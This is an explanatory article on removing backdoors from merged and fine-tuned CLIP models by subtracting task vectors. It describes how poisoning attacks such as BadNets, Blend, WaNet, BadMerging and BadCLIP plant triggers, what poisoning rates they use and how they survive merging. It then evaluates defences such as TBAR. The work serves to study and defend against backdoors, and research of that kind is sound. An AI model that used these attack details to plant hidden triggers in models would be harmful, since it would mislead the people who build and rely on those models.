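# Removing backdoors from merged models by subtracting vectors built from known triggers

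## Merged models, task vectors and backdoors

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a network learns in training. The networks must all start as copies of the same large general-purpose model, called the pre-trained model. Different people fine-tune the copies, which means training them further on data for a particular job. Whoever merges the copies then adds together the changes to their weights, without any retraining. The merged model can do several jobs, or do one job better. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. A single copy that a contributor has poisoned can be enough to carry a backdoor into the merged model.

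*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to propose a defence against backdoors the defender knows nothing about. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger in a spare copy of the model, records the weight changes it causes, and subtracts those changes from the merged model. This depends on two backdoors made by different people, with different triggers, changing the weights in similar enough ways for one to cancel the other, which is far from obvious.

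### Why people merge models

A company that has fine-tuned one model to recognise traffic signs and another to recognise pet breeds has to store two models, and neither benefits from what the other learned. Running both and pooling their answers (an ensemble) doubles the computation. Training a single model on both tasks requires gathering all the data in one place, and the model is expensive to update. Merging the two models avoids these problems. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that a merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the models it combines. They also report that merging went from a niche technique to a mainstream part of building language models in about two years, helped by toolkits such as MergeKit, and that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards.

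Averaging weights usually fails for networks trained separately from scratch, because the order of the units inside each network is arbitrary and the average mixes unrelated features. It can work for fine-tuned copies of one model because they keep the roles that pre-training gave to each unit and their weights stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. If you average two models, the loss (the error that training reduces) of the average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. In practice, this rules out merging arbitrary downloaded models. The experiments in *Model Merging* (2026) used 27 models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, all descended from the same language model, Mistral-7B.

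### Task vectors and the merge formula

The idea of treating a fine-tuned skill as something to add or subtract comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ₀ for the pre-trained weights and θᵢ for the weights after fine-tuning on task i. The task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

To merge n models, one adds their task vectors back to the pre-trained weights, each multiplied by a merging coefficient λ:

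θₘ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pre-trained model, 0.58 in one fine-tuned copy and 0.48 in another. The two task vectors' entries for that weight are +0.08 and −0.02. With both coefficients at 0.3, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.024 − 0.006 = 0.518. Merging consists of doing this calculation for every weight in the network.

Merging methods set the coefficients in different ways. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most common conventions. Simple averaging sets every coefficient to 1/n and suits models fine-tuned for the same task. Task arithmetic, as a merging method, sets every coefficient to 0.3 regardless of the number of models and suits models fine-tuned for different tasks. Other methods tune the coefficients. *ACLArena* (2026) compares equal weights with coefficients found by searching on validation data and with a scheme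 that gives weaker skills a larger share.

Most experiments on backdoors in merged models use CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when an image and a text belong together. CLIP can then classify a picture by encoding the name of every candidate class and picking the name whose list is most similar to the picture's. People who fine-tune CLIP for merging normally leave the text encoder unchanged, so the merge changes only the image encoder.

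Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors on CLIP with eight image tasks, including car models, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. A model made by adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialist models. With all eight added, the best merged model kept 91.2%. They also searched Hugging Face for models compatible with the text model T5, found 427, and tried adding each one's task vector to their own fine-tuned models. The average score on four language tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small, but an attacker would benefit if this procedure became common, because it involves trying strangers' files and keeping whichever scores best.

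The defence relies on negation, which means subtracting a task vector to weaken the behaviour it encodes. On ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP versions tested, subtracting each task's own vector cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Using random vectors of the same size instead left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the direction of the change matters and not just its size. Training the model to do badly on the tasks lowered accuracy on them to 3.9%, but it also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

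Negation also worked on text. The same researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

These are good results, but in each case the researchers built the vector from examples of exactly the behaviour they wanted to remove. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has no such examples, and there is reason to expect an unrelated vector to do little. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between the task vectors of different tasks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This low similarity helps merging, since skills that point in separate directions interfere less, but for the defence it raises the question of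 whether backdoors are any more alike than tasks are.

### Backdoors and their triggers

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers added extra pictures of stop signs to the training data, each with a square yellow sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled them as speed limits. The yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class (the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive), and training data containing such pictures is a poisoned set.

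The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy (CA), the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

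A buyer who checks this detector on a validation set will see nothing wrong, because the validation set contains no yellow squares. Accuracy on speed-limit signs does drop from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the average hides this, and the buyer would need a detector without the backdoor for comparison to notice it. An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged CA, so a defence has to lower the ASR without lowering the CA.

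Researchers have since tried many kinds of trigger, and three of them recur in the work on merging:

- BadNets, after the paper, now stands for a fixed patch that covers a small part of the image.
- Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, faintly into the whole image, so that at a blend ratio of 0.2 each pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths photograph.
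- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly with a smooth warp; in their inspection test people failed to spot 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% of those with patches and 1.4% of the blends.

### One poisoned contributor among several

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways for an attacker to get a poisoned model into a merge. The attacker can upload one to a public platform, with scores good enough to attract users, or can join a project in which several companies pool models trained on private data. *BADTV* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of people who download task vectors on their own, as they would install an app. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker contributes a single model and does not know the other tasks, the merging method or the coefficients. The attacker does have the pre-trained weights,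 because contributing to a merge requires them.

The defender is the person merging the models. In Pawlak and colleagues' setup, the defender chooses the merging method and the coefficients but cannot see anyone's training data. The defender also does not know the trigger or which models, if any, are poisoned. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, also assume the defender does not know this, but they give the defender a dataset to work with.

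Merging by itself gives the defender some protection. Following Zhu and colleagues, split the attacker's task vector into two parts, c + b, where c is the honest change for the task and b is the change that produces the backdoor. Now average ten models fine-tuned for the same task, nine of them clean. Each coefficient is 0.1. If all ten had learned the same honest change, the merged model would be

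θₘ = θ₀ + 0.1 × (10c + b) = θ₀ + c + 0.1b

The merged model has the skill at full strength, because ten people contributed it, but the backdoor at only a tenth of its strength. Task vectors from real models are less alike than this example assumes. Pawlak and colleagues found cosine similarities of about 0.55 between task vectors for the same task, but the dilution of b does not depend on that similarity.

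Keeping a tenth of the weight change often leaves almost none of the attack, because a classifier outputs only the best-matching class. Zhang and colleagues plotted where CLIP's image encoder places triggered pictures as the attacker's coefficient changes. At a coefficient of 1, the pictures cluster in the region of the target class. As the coefficient falls, they move back towards the region that matches their real content, and once they cross the class boundary, the classifier labels them correctly again.

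Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging, the attack their paper is named after, to survive this whether the defender picks a large or a small coefficient. The table compares it with an ordinary BadNets patch on CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, two sets of everyday images with 100 classes each.

| Model tested | Attack | ASR, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model alone | BadNets | 100% | 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
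| Six different tasks, coefficient 0.3 | BadNets | 4.99% | 1.09% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ten models for one task, coefficient 0.1 | BadNets | 0.2% | 0.26% | Pawlak and colleagues |
| Poisoned model alone | BadMerging | 100% | 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Six different tasks, coefficient 0.3 | BadMerging | 98.14% | 99.98% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ten models for one task, coefficient 0.1 | BadMerging | 27.29% | 84.01% | Pawlak and colleagues |

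A merge of six clean models mistakenly gives the target label to 0.18% of triggered CIFAR100 images. The BadNets patch therefore has almost no effect in the ten-model average. But the strongest older attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, which adjusts its trigger during training, still reached 28% under one merging method.

BadMerging works under a range of conditions. With a patch covering 1% of the image, its ASR on CIFAR100 stayed between 96.7% and 99.5% under five merging methods. It was 92.5% when eight tasks were merged instead of six. The attack can also affect tasks that the attacker never contributed to. In one test, the poisoned model was a CIFAR100 classifier, and the merged model labelled 96% of triggered photographs in a car-recognition task as an "Acura RL". According to Pawlak and colleagues, the attack survives merging because the trigger exploits a weakness already present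 in the pre-trained model (an inherent trigger, in their term). Every contributor's copy starts from that model, so averaging the copies dilutes the attacker's changes but leaves the weakness in place.

Dilution still weakens the attack, as the last row of the table shows, but how much is hard to predict. On CIFAR100 the 27% figure has a standard deviation of 12 points, and on ImageNet100 most of the attack remains. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor in either case. The ImageNet100 merge that included the BadMerging model scored 85.91% on ordinary images, and the merge of ten clean models scored 85.88%.

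## How a defensive vector is built and subtracted

A defender can build a defensive vector with the same tools contributors use to make their models. This requires a trigger, some training data, one or two training runs and a subtraction. The difficult choices are which two models to compare and how much of the difference to remove from the merged model.

### From a trigger to a subtraction

The defender first chooses a trigger. Pawlak and colleagues used a white square of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers about 1% of the image. To stamp it on an image x, they use a pattern δ and a mask m, which is 1 for the pixels under the square and 0 for all the others:

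x′ = m × δ + (1 − m) × x

Pixels under the mask take the pattern's colour, and the rest stay unchanged. The defender also picks a target class, which can differ from the attacker's. The training data can come from a different task than the attacker's.

Next, the defender makes a poisoned set. A small share of triggered images is enough to plant a backdoor. Hsu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images in their attacks, and Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues poisoned 3% in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025).

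The defender then fine-tunes a model on the poisoned set. Like every contributor's model, it must start from the shared pre-trained model. The defender should keep the learning rate (the size of the steps in training) low, because Ilharco and colleagues found that a high rate harms models built by adding task vectors more than it harms the fine-tuned models themselves. They also found that the direction of a task vector settles early. Vectors taken after a few hundred training steps worked about as well in a merge as the final ones, which suggests that making a defensive vector could take little compute. Ilharco and colleagues measured this on ordinary tasks, though, and a backdoor may take longer to settle.

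The difference between two sets of weights gives the defensive vector v. The defender multiplies it by a subtraction coefficient h and takes it away from the merged model:

θ′ = θₘ − h × v

The weight from the earlier example came out of the merge at 0.518. If v is −0.04 at that position and h is 0.3, subtracting hv gives a new weight of 0.518 + 0.012 = 0.530. Because merging is only addition, the defender can also include v in the merge itself, with a coefficient of −h, and get the same result.

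Finally, the defender has to check whether the subtraction worked. Measuring clean accuracy (CA) requires ordinary test images from every task in the merge, since the subtraction can damage skills unrelated to the trigger. Measuring attack success rate (ASR) requires test images with the attacker's trigger on them, which researchers have because they made the attack themselves.

Another useful control, which Ilharco and colleagues used for ordinary tasks, is to repeat the measurement with a random vector the same size as v in every layer. If the random vector lowers the ASR just as much, the backdoor was simply fragile, and the drop was not due to anything specific to the defensive vector.

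### Which two models to compare

Hsu and colleagues compare a poisoned model with the pre-trained model. Pawlak and colleagues compare it with a clean model trained on the same task, and call the difference a backdoor vector. Abdelraheem and colleagues train the suspect model further on triggered images and compare the result with the suspect model before this training.

| Difference | What the defender needs | What the vector holds besides a backdoor |
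|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model minus pre-trained model | The pre-trained model, a labelled dataset, any trigger, one training run | Everything the model learned about the dataset's task |
| Poisoned model minus clean model | The same, plus a second training run on clean data | Chance differences between the two runs |
| Retrained suspect model minus suspect model | The suspect model, a small set of images, the attacker's trigger and target class | Possibly a general push towards the target class |

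One way to build the defensive vector v is to subtract the pre-trained model's weights from a poisoned model's weights, which gives the poisoned model's task vector. If the defender trained the poisoned model on traffic signs and the merged model has to read traffic signs, subtracting v removes some of that skill along with any backdoor. Training on an unrelated task avoids this direct damage, but then a large part of v has nothing to do with backdoors. The defender could instead put the trigger on every training image. Hsu and colleagues use this approach in designing their own attack, reasoning that a vector learned only from triggered images should not affect clean accuracy.

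**Poisoned minus clean.** Here the honest part of the training is supposed to cancel, because both models learned the same task. How well it cancels depends on how similar the two runs were. Pawlak and colleagues' cosine of about 0.55 between task vectors for the same task suggests that the cancellation can be poor. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine differ by a vector of length

√(2 − 2 × 0.55) ≈ 0.95

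The difference between two clean models trained separately on the same task would therefore be nearly as long as a whole task vector, even though it contains no backdoor. Using the same random seed and image order for both runs should reduce this difference. It may not do much harm, since Pawlak and colleagues could add a backdoor vector to a clean model without lowering its accuracy on ordinary images. But it makes v longer and dilutes the backdoor part that the defender wants.

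One way to build the vector v is to retrain the suspect model on triggered images, then subtract its original weights from the retrained ones. The suspect model has already learned its tasks, so v should contain little task learning. Abdelraheem and colleagues used 2,000 triggered images for classifiers trained on one task, and 1,500 triggered image-caption pairs for complete CLIP models. Mixing in clean images gave a worse balance between attack success rate and clean accuracy. A likely reason is that training on clean images also moves the weights in directions that help the task, so subtracting v removes some of that ability. Even without clean images, v probably contains more than the backdoor. Every image in the set has the same label, so the model may learn to favour that label in general, and subtracting v could make it avoid that class even on ordinary images.

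To build this cleaner vector, the defender must know the attacker's trigger or have a good reconstruction of it. The other two methods work with any trigger, so they appeal to defenders who do not know whether a backdoor is present.

### What subtraction can remove

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the match between the two vectors. Write b for the weight change that produces the attacker's backdoor, and suppose that the merged model contains a times b. In the average of ten models described earlier, a was 0.1. Let the defensive vector v have the same length as b, and let c be the cosine similarity between them. (In the earlier example c stood for the honest change in the weights; from here on it is the cosine.)

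Any such v splits into a part along b and a part perpendicular to it:

v = c × b + √(1 − c²) × u

Here u has the same length as b and is perpendicular to it. Subtracting h × v from a × b leaves

(a − hc) × b − h√(1 − c²) × u

The first term is what remains of the backdoor. The second is a change in directions unrelated to the backdoor, which the defender has added as a side effect and which may damage the model's skills. With a = 1, the formula gives:

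| Cosine c | Coefficient h | Backdoor remaining | Unrelated change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0 | any | 1 | h |

Hsu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 when they tested defensive vectors. At that coefficient, 90% of the backdoor remains after subtraction even if the defensive vector points in exactly the right direction (a cosine of 1).

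With a cosine of 0.5, cancelling the backdoor completely requires a coefficient of 2. This removes a change of length 1 but adds an unrelated change of length 1.73, which is a poor trade if the model is sensitive to such changes. A more cautious defender might choose the coefficient that brings the weights closest to those of the model without the backdoor. That coefficient is h = ac, or 0.5 here, and it removes only a quarter of the backdoor.

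If the cosine is 0, subtracting v leaves the backdoor intact whatever the coefficient, and changes the model only in ways unrelated to it. A negative cosine would be worse, since subtracting v would then strengthen the backdoor.

In theory, merging makes the backdoor easier to remove. Complete cancellation requires h = a/c, so when the merge has already cut a to 0.1, the defender needs only a tenth of the coefficient required without merging. Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models and tried subtraction coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If v and b are equally long, a coefficient of 0.3 cancels the backdoor completely when their cosine is one third, but it also adds an unrelated change 0.28 times the length of v. At a higher cosine, the same coefficient overshoots and leaves the weights shifted in the direction opposite to the backdoor.

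v and b will rarely be the same length. If v is r times as long as b, then hr replaces h in the formula. Longer training usually gives a longer vector, so a coefficient of 0.3 may be a much stronger intervention in one experiment than in another. Impurities in v also lower its cosine with b. Suppose a defender compares a poisoned model with the pre-trained model, and the backdoor part of v happens to be identical to b. If v also contains a task part that is equally long and perpendicular to b, its cosine with b is only 1/√2, or about 0.71.

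### Why the arithmetic is only a guide

The model's behaviour matters more than its weights, and the two may not change in proportion. As with dilution in a merge, the ASR can stay near 100% while the backdoor shrinks, then suddenly collapse. Depending on how robust the backdoor is, it may vanish when the defender has removed a third of it or survive the loss of nine tenths. With an inherent trigger, even reducing a to zero would not remove the weakness in the pre-trained model, because that weakness is not part of b.

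Pawlak and colleagues list the assumption that task vectors add up linearly among the limitations of their work. They expect it to hold for large models with a lot of pre-training. Zhu and colleagues give a bound on how far it can fail when someone mixes two fine-tuned models. Suppose the mixture takes a share α of one model and 1 − α of the other. Its features (the internal numbers from which a classifier reads off the label) then differ from the same mixture of the two models' features by at most

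α(1 − α) × M × d² / 2

where d is the distance between the two models' weights and M limits how sharply the features can curve as the weights change. The approximation is therefore good for models that lie close together in a flat region.

That bound covers points between two models, but subtraction moves to a point outside that range. If the defender starts at the suspect model and moves away from its retrained copy by h times the distance between them, a similar argument gives a bound of h(1 + h) × M × d² / 2. At h = 0.1 this is 0.055 × M × d². At h = 2 it is 3 × M × d², or 24 times the bound for an equal mixture of the two models. The real errors may be far smaller than these upper limits, but the limits are a good reason to distrust the table's second row, where the backdoor disappears only after a very large step.

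Abdelraheem and colleagues start from a different assumption, called weight disentanglement. They assume that the backdoored model responds to clean images as if only the clean part of the weight change were present, and to triggered images as if only the trigger part were. If this holds, a defender can subtract the trigger part without harming clean accuracy, even though the network is far from linear. The assumption has to be tested experimentally. It concerns the attacker's own trigger direction, so it does not rule out harm from the unrelated change that a badly matched vector introduces.

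### Choosing the coefficient without the attacker's trigger

For ordinary tasks, there is a standard way to choose the coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the same 95% threshold and compares methods by how far they can lower accuracy on the unwanted task while still meeting it.

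A defender can apply this rule without knowing the trigger, since it needs only clean test images. The rule limits how much the defender subtracts, but it doesn't test whether the subtraction removed the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues' ImageNet100 merge scored 85.91% on clean images, so the rule would let accuracy fall to 81.6%, a loss of more than four points, whether or not the model contained a backdoor.

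No coefficient is safe in every case. Pawlak and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.5 typically reduced accuracy by less than one point, but when Zhu and colleagues tried the same defence on a merge of six different tasks, average accuracy fell by 20.8 points.

Increasing the coefficient further also brings diminishing returns. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tests negation with vectors taken from a different model. At first, accuracy on the unwanted task fell steeply while accuracy on two control tasks barely changed. Past a coefficient of 1, all three fell together. Close to complete removal, control accuracy dropped 25 points while the unwanted task lost its last eight. A defender who can measure only control accuracy would notice the damage but could not tell how little of the unwanted behavior the extra subtraction was removing.

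The coefficient is easy to tune when the defender knows the attacker's trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues measure ASR and CA on a small validation set over a grid of coefficients and pick the best one. The choice doesn't have to be precise, since changing the coefficient by 10% in either direction had almost no effect on the ASR in their test with WaNet triggers.

When the vector comes from a separate model, a defender without that trigger can't evaluate the subtraction by measuring the ASR of their own trigger. The merged model was never trained on the defender's white square, so the square has almost no effect on it before the subtraction, and its ASR is already too low to fall noticeably.

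A trigger reconstructed from the suspect model is more useful, because the model does respond to it. Abdelraheem and colleagues raise the coefficient until the reconstructed trigger stops working, then continue for typically ten more steps unless clean accuracy drops below a floor. The floor is 90% of the original accuracy for the smaller CLIP model and 98% for the larger one. They added the extra steps because the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the reconstructed trigger's ASR had reached zero. They could see this only because they had the real trigger, so a defender who copies the rule assumes that a new attack will behave like the ones they tested.

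The defender could also choose h by testing it on a practice backdoor. They would poison one contribution with a second trigger of their own, merge it with the others, and raise h until the practice backdoor stops working. That value of h suits the real attack only if both backdoors respond to v in the same way, which the defender cannot check.

Published results can therefore make a defence look more effective than it is if the researchers had access to the attacker's trigger when they chose the coefficient. Zhu and colleagues address this with Path-ASR, which averages the ASR over the full range of strengths at which their defence can be applied, so a defence scores well only if it does not depend on a lucky choice of coefficient.

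## Removing a backdoor when the defender has the attacker's trigger

A defender who has the attacker's trigger can build the vector from the exact behaviour they need to remove. Abdelraheem and colleagues proposed TBAR ("Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic") for this case in October 2025. As described earlier, it subtracts h × v from the suspect model's weights θₛ, where v is the change in weights caused by further training on triggered images. The results are the strongest evidence that subtraction can remove a backdoor.

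### Why a separate direction might exist

Subtraction works cleanly only if some change to the weights affects triggered images and no others. Such a change is not guaranteed to exist in every neural network. The argument that one exists in CLIP starts from weight disentanglement, which *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) introduced to explain why adding and subtracting task vectors works.

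Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on an input x. Take two tasks with task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, and suppose that their inputs, D₁ and D₂, do not overlap. The model is weight disentangled for these tasks if, over some range of coefficients,

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁) when x is in D₁

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₂τ₂) when x is in D₂

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in neither

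If this holds when someone merges a car classifier with a digit classifier, the merged model classifies photographs of cars just as it would without the digit vector.

Real models satisfy this only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also define a disentanglement error ξ. For classifiers it is the sum of two disagreement rates:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = P₁(the model with both vectors and the model with only λ₁τ₁ disagree) + P₂(the model with both vectors and the model with only λ₂τ₂ disagree)

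Here P₁ is the share of inputs from D₁, and P₂ is the share from D₂. The error ranges from 0, for perfect disentanglement, to 2. In CLIP, it is small near the pre-trained weights and grows once the coefficients exceed 1. Disentanglement comes from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks, the single-task models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their vectors gave 5.5%, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3%.

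Abdelraheem and colleagues apply the idea to backdoors by treating clean and triggered images as two tasks. If the two tasks are disentangled, some direction in weight space affects the model's behavior only on triggered images, and the defender has to estimate that direction.

The formula also implies that, once the trigger vector is subtracted, triggered images get the pre-trained model's output, f(x; θ₀). A triggered CIFAR100 image would no longer be classified as the target class, but it would also lose the benefit of fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on that dataset from 62% to 89%. A real network probably does better than this, since what it learned about dogs should still help when a small patch covers part of the dog.

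It is also unclear why disentanglement should hold for a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that disentanglement describes an outcome without explaining it. They prove, under a linear approximation of the network, that it follows when two tasks rely on separate internal features. The proof does not cover tasks that share features, and a photograph of a dog shares almost all its features with the same photograph plus a sticker. The evidence that disentanglement holds for backdoors therefore has to come from measurement.

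To measure it, Abdelraheem and colleagues found the coefficient h* that brought the ASR to zero and took h*v as the trigger's vector. They assigned the rest of what the suspect model had learned to the clean task:

τ_clean = (θₛ − θ₀) − h*v

Their maps of the error show a large region of low values around the centre for all three triggers they tried. Part of this test overlaps with measuring clean accuracy. When both coefficients are 1, the two vectors add up to the suspect model, so the clean half of the error is the fraction of clean images that the repaired and suspect models classify differently. The triggered half is a harder test, because it is low at that point only if adding h*v alone to the pre-trained model makes it classify triggered images as the target class.

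### Results on single classifiers

The main experiments used ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and left the text encoder unchanged. Abdelraheem and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers on CIFAR100, SUN397 (scenes in 397 classes) and 45,000 images from ImageNet-1K (the 1,000-class version of ImageNet). The BadNets trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel square of random noise at a random position, the Blend trigger was noise over the whole image at a ratio of 0.2, and the WaNet trigger warped the image. The target class was "orange" for CIFAR100 and ImageNet-1K and "river" for SUN397.

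They set aside the 2,000 triggered images for each vector before planting the backdoor. The figures are averages over four random seeds.

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | BadNets | 99.96% | 0.02% | 88.77% | 85.61% |
| CIFAR100 | Blend | 99.98% | 0.18% | 88.71% | 85.17% |
| CIFAR100 | WaNet | 99.72% | 0.04% | 88.66% | 87.61% |
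| ImageNet-1K | BadNets | 93.56% | 1.96% | 67.23% | 63.85% |
| ImageNet-1K | Blend | 99.91% | 0.00% | 67.50% | 66.06% |
| ImageNet-1K | WaNet | 99.86% | 0.00% | 67.64% | 65.77% |
| SUN397 | BadNets | 91.40% | 1.25% | 74.43% | 70.68% |
| SUN397 | Blend | 99.92% | 0.00% | 74.72% | 73.36% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 99.62% | 0.00% | 74.71% | 73.31% |

The final ASR is below 2% in every row. Removing a BadNets patch lowered clean accuracy by more than three points on all three datasets. Removing the other triggers lowered it by between one and two points, except for Blend on CIFAR100, where it fell by 3.5 points.

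Abdelraheem and colleagues summarise the damage as the share of clean accuracy that survives, about 96% on average. This measure understates the damage to what fine-tuning added when CLIP was already good at the task. On ImageNet-1K, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59.58% to 67.23%, and removing the BadNets backdoor erased 3.4 of those 7.7 points, or 44% of the gain. On CIFAR100, where fine-tuning added 26 points, the loss was 12% of the gain.

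They report no control with random vectors, so their figures do not show how much a random change of the same size would have lowered ASR. It would probably have lowered it only a little, because random vectors had a weak effect in Ilharco and colleagues' tests on ordinary tasks.

Removing backdoors reduced clean accuracy more in other kinds of network. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional image model, removing the BadNets patch from a SUN397 classifier lowered the ASR from 99.99% to 5.11% and clean accuracy from 76.99% to 67.48%. In a transformer pre-trained without text by a method called DINO, the Blend and WaNet removals each lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR100 by about five points.

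### Whole CLIP models and an optimised patch

Abdelraheem and colleagues then put backdoors into complete CLIP models, training the image and text encoders together on 500,000 captioned pictures from the web. They poisoned 1,500 of these by adding a trigger to the picture and using a caption that contained the word "banana". They used another 1,500 triggered pairs to remove the backdoors and measured the results on ImageNet-1K.

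One of the triggers came from BadCLIP, an attack designed to withstand defences that retrain CLIP on clean data. The attacker optimises a patch against the model instead of using an arbitrary one, here with 9,500 clean images and 1,800 real images of the target class. On ViT-L/14, the largest model in these tests, subtraction cut BadCLIP's ASR from 99.97% to 0.14% and clean accuracy from 74.83% to 72.67%. The ASRs of the BadNets, Blend and WaNet backdoors also fell below 0.2%, each with a loss of less than one point of accuracy. The smaller ViT-B/32 lost more accuracy, falling 4.8 points in the BadCLIP test. This fits Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that larger models are more disentangled.

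Three defences that fine-tune the model on 100,000 clean pairs did far worse against BadCLIP, leaving an ASR of 73.6% to 99.3% on ViT-L/14. But those defences don't use the trigger, so the comparison mainly measures how much knowing the trigger helps.

Gradient ascent is a fairer comparison because it uses the same triggered pairs, training the model to increase its loss on them. Against BadCLIP on ViT-L/14, it reached an ASR of 0.02% and a clean accuracy of 73.20%, both slightly better than with subtraction.

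The two methods are close relatives. Write L for the loss on triggered images. One step of ordinary training with step size η changes the weights by v = −η∇L. Subtracting hv from the suspect model then gives

θₛ − hv = θₛ + hη∇L

and this is one step of gradient ascent. The methods diverge only over many steps. The loss has no upper limit, so ascent can go on pushing the weights indefinitely. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' tests it matched TBAR after one or two passes through the data, and then clean accuracy often collapsed. TBAR trains in the opposite direction, where the loss is already near its minimum, and then moves the weights along a single straight line. A defender who has gone too far along that line can lower h without training anything again.

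Subtraction also did little harm to accuracy on datasets outside the test. Removing the BadNets backdoor from ViT-B/32 this way lowered accuracy on SUN397 from 63.2% to 61.5% and left accuracy on CIFAR100 at 63.9%, whereas CleanCLIP, one of the clean-data defences, reduced CIFAR100 accuracy to 48.4%. The method also does not need a lot of data. Adding more triggered pairs brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the defender's main problem is having the right trigger.

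### The same trigger on other datasets and labels

A vector would be much more useful if a defender could build it once and apply it to many models. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by extracting vectors from a backdoored ImageNet-1K classifier and subtracting them from classifiers trained on CIFAR100 and SUN397. All the classifiers had the same trigger. Its target class was "orange" in the ImageNet-1K and CIFAR100 classifiers and "river" in the SUN397 classifiers.

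| Trigger | Model repaired | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR100 | 99.93% | 0.02% | 88.82% | 84.59% |
| BadNets | SUN397 | 91.20% | 0.99% | 74.76% | 69.29% |
| Blend | CIFAR100 | 99.98% | 0.48% | 88.78% | 84.49% |
| Blend | SUN397 | 99.85% | 5.08% | 74.81% | 62.91% |
| WaNet | CIFAR100 | 99.80% | 0.53% | 88.78% | 87.43% |
| WaNet | SUN397 | 99.80% | 1.72% | 74.91% | 73.84% |

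On CIFAR100, the borrowed vectors worked almost as well as those built from CIFAR100 and lowered clean accuracy by at most about one extra point. The SUN397 results are more surprising, because a vector that only pushed triggered images away from "orange" should not correct images that the backdoor misclassifies as "river". A plausible explanation is that a backdoor has to detect the trigger before it can change an image's classification, and that the vector weakens this detection. Abdelraheem and colleagues similarly conclude that the vector captures a general pattern of misdirection tied to the trigger rather than to one label.

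Blend on SUN397 is the weakest case. About 5% of the attack survived, and clean accuracy fell by 11.9 points, compared with 1.4 points when the vector came from SUN397 itself. The repaired model scored 62.91%, barely above CLIP's 61.46% before fine-tuning, so the subtraction removed nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning. This matches the earlier calculation for a poorly aligned vector. The dataset and the label both changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The WaNet vector, however, transferred to SUN397 with a loss of only 1.1 points of clean accuracy.

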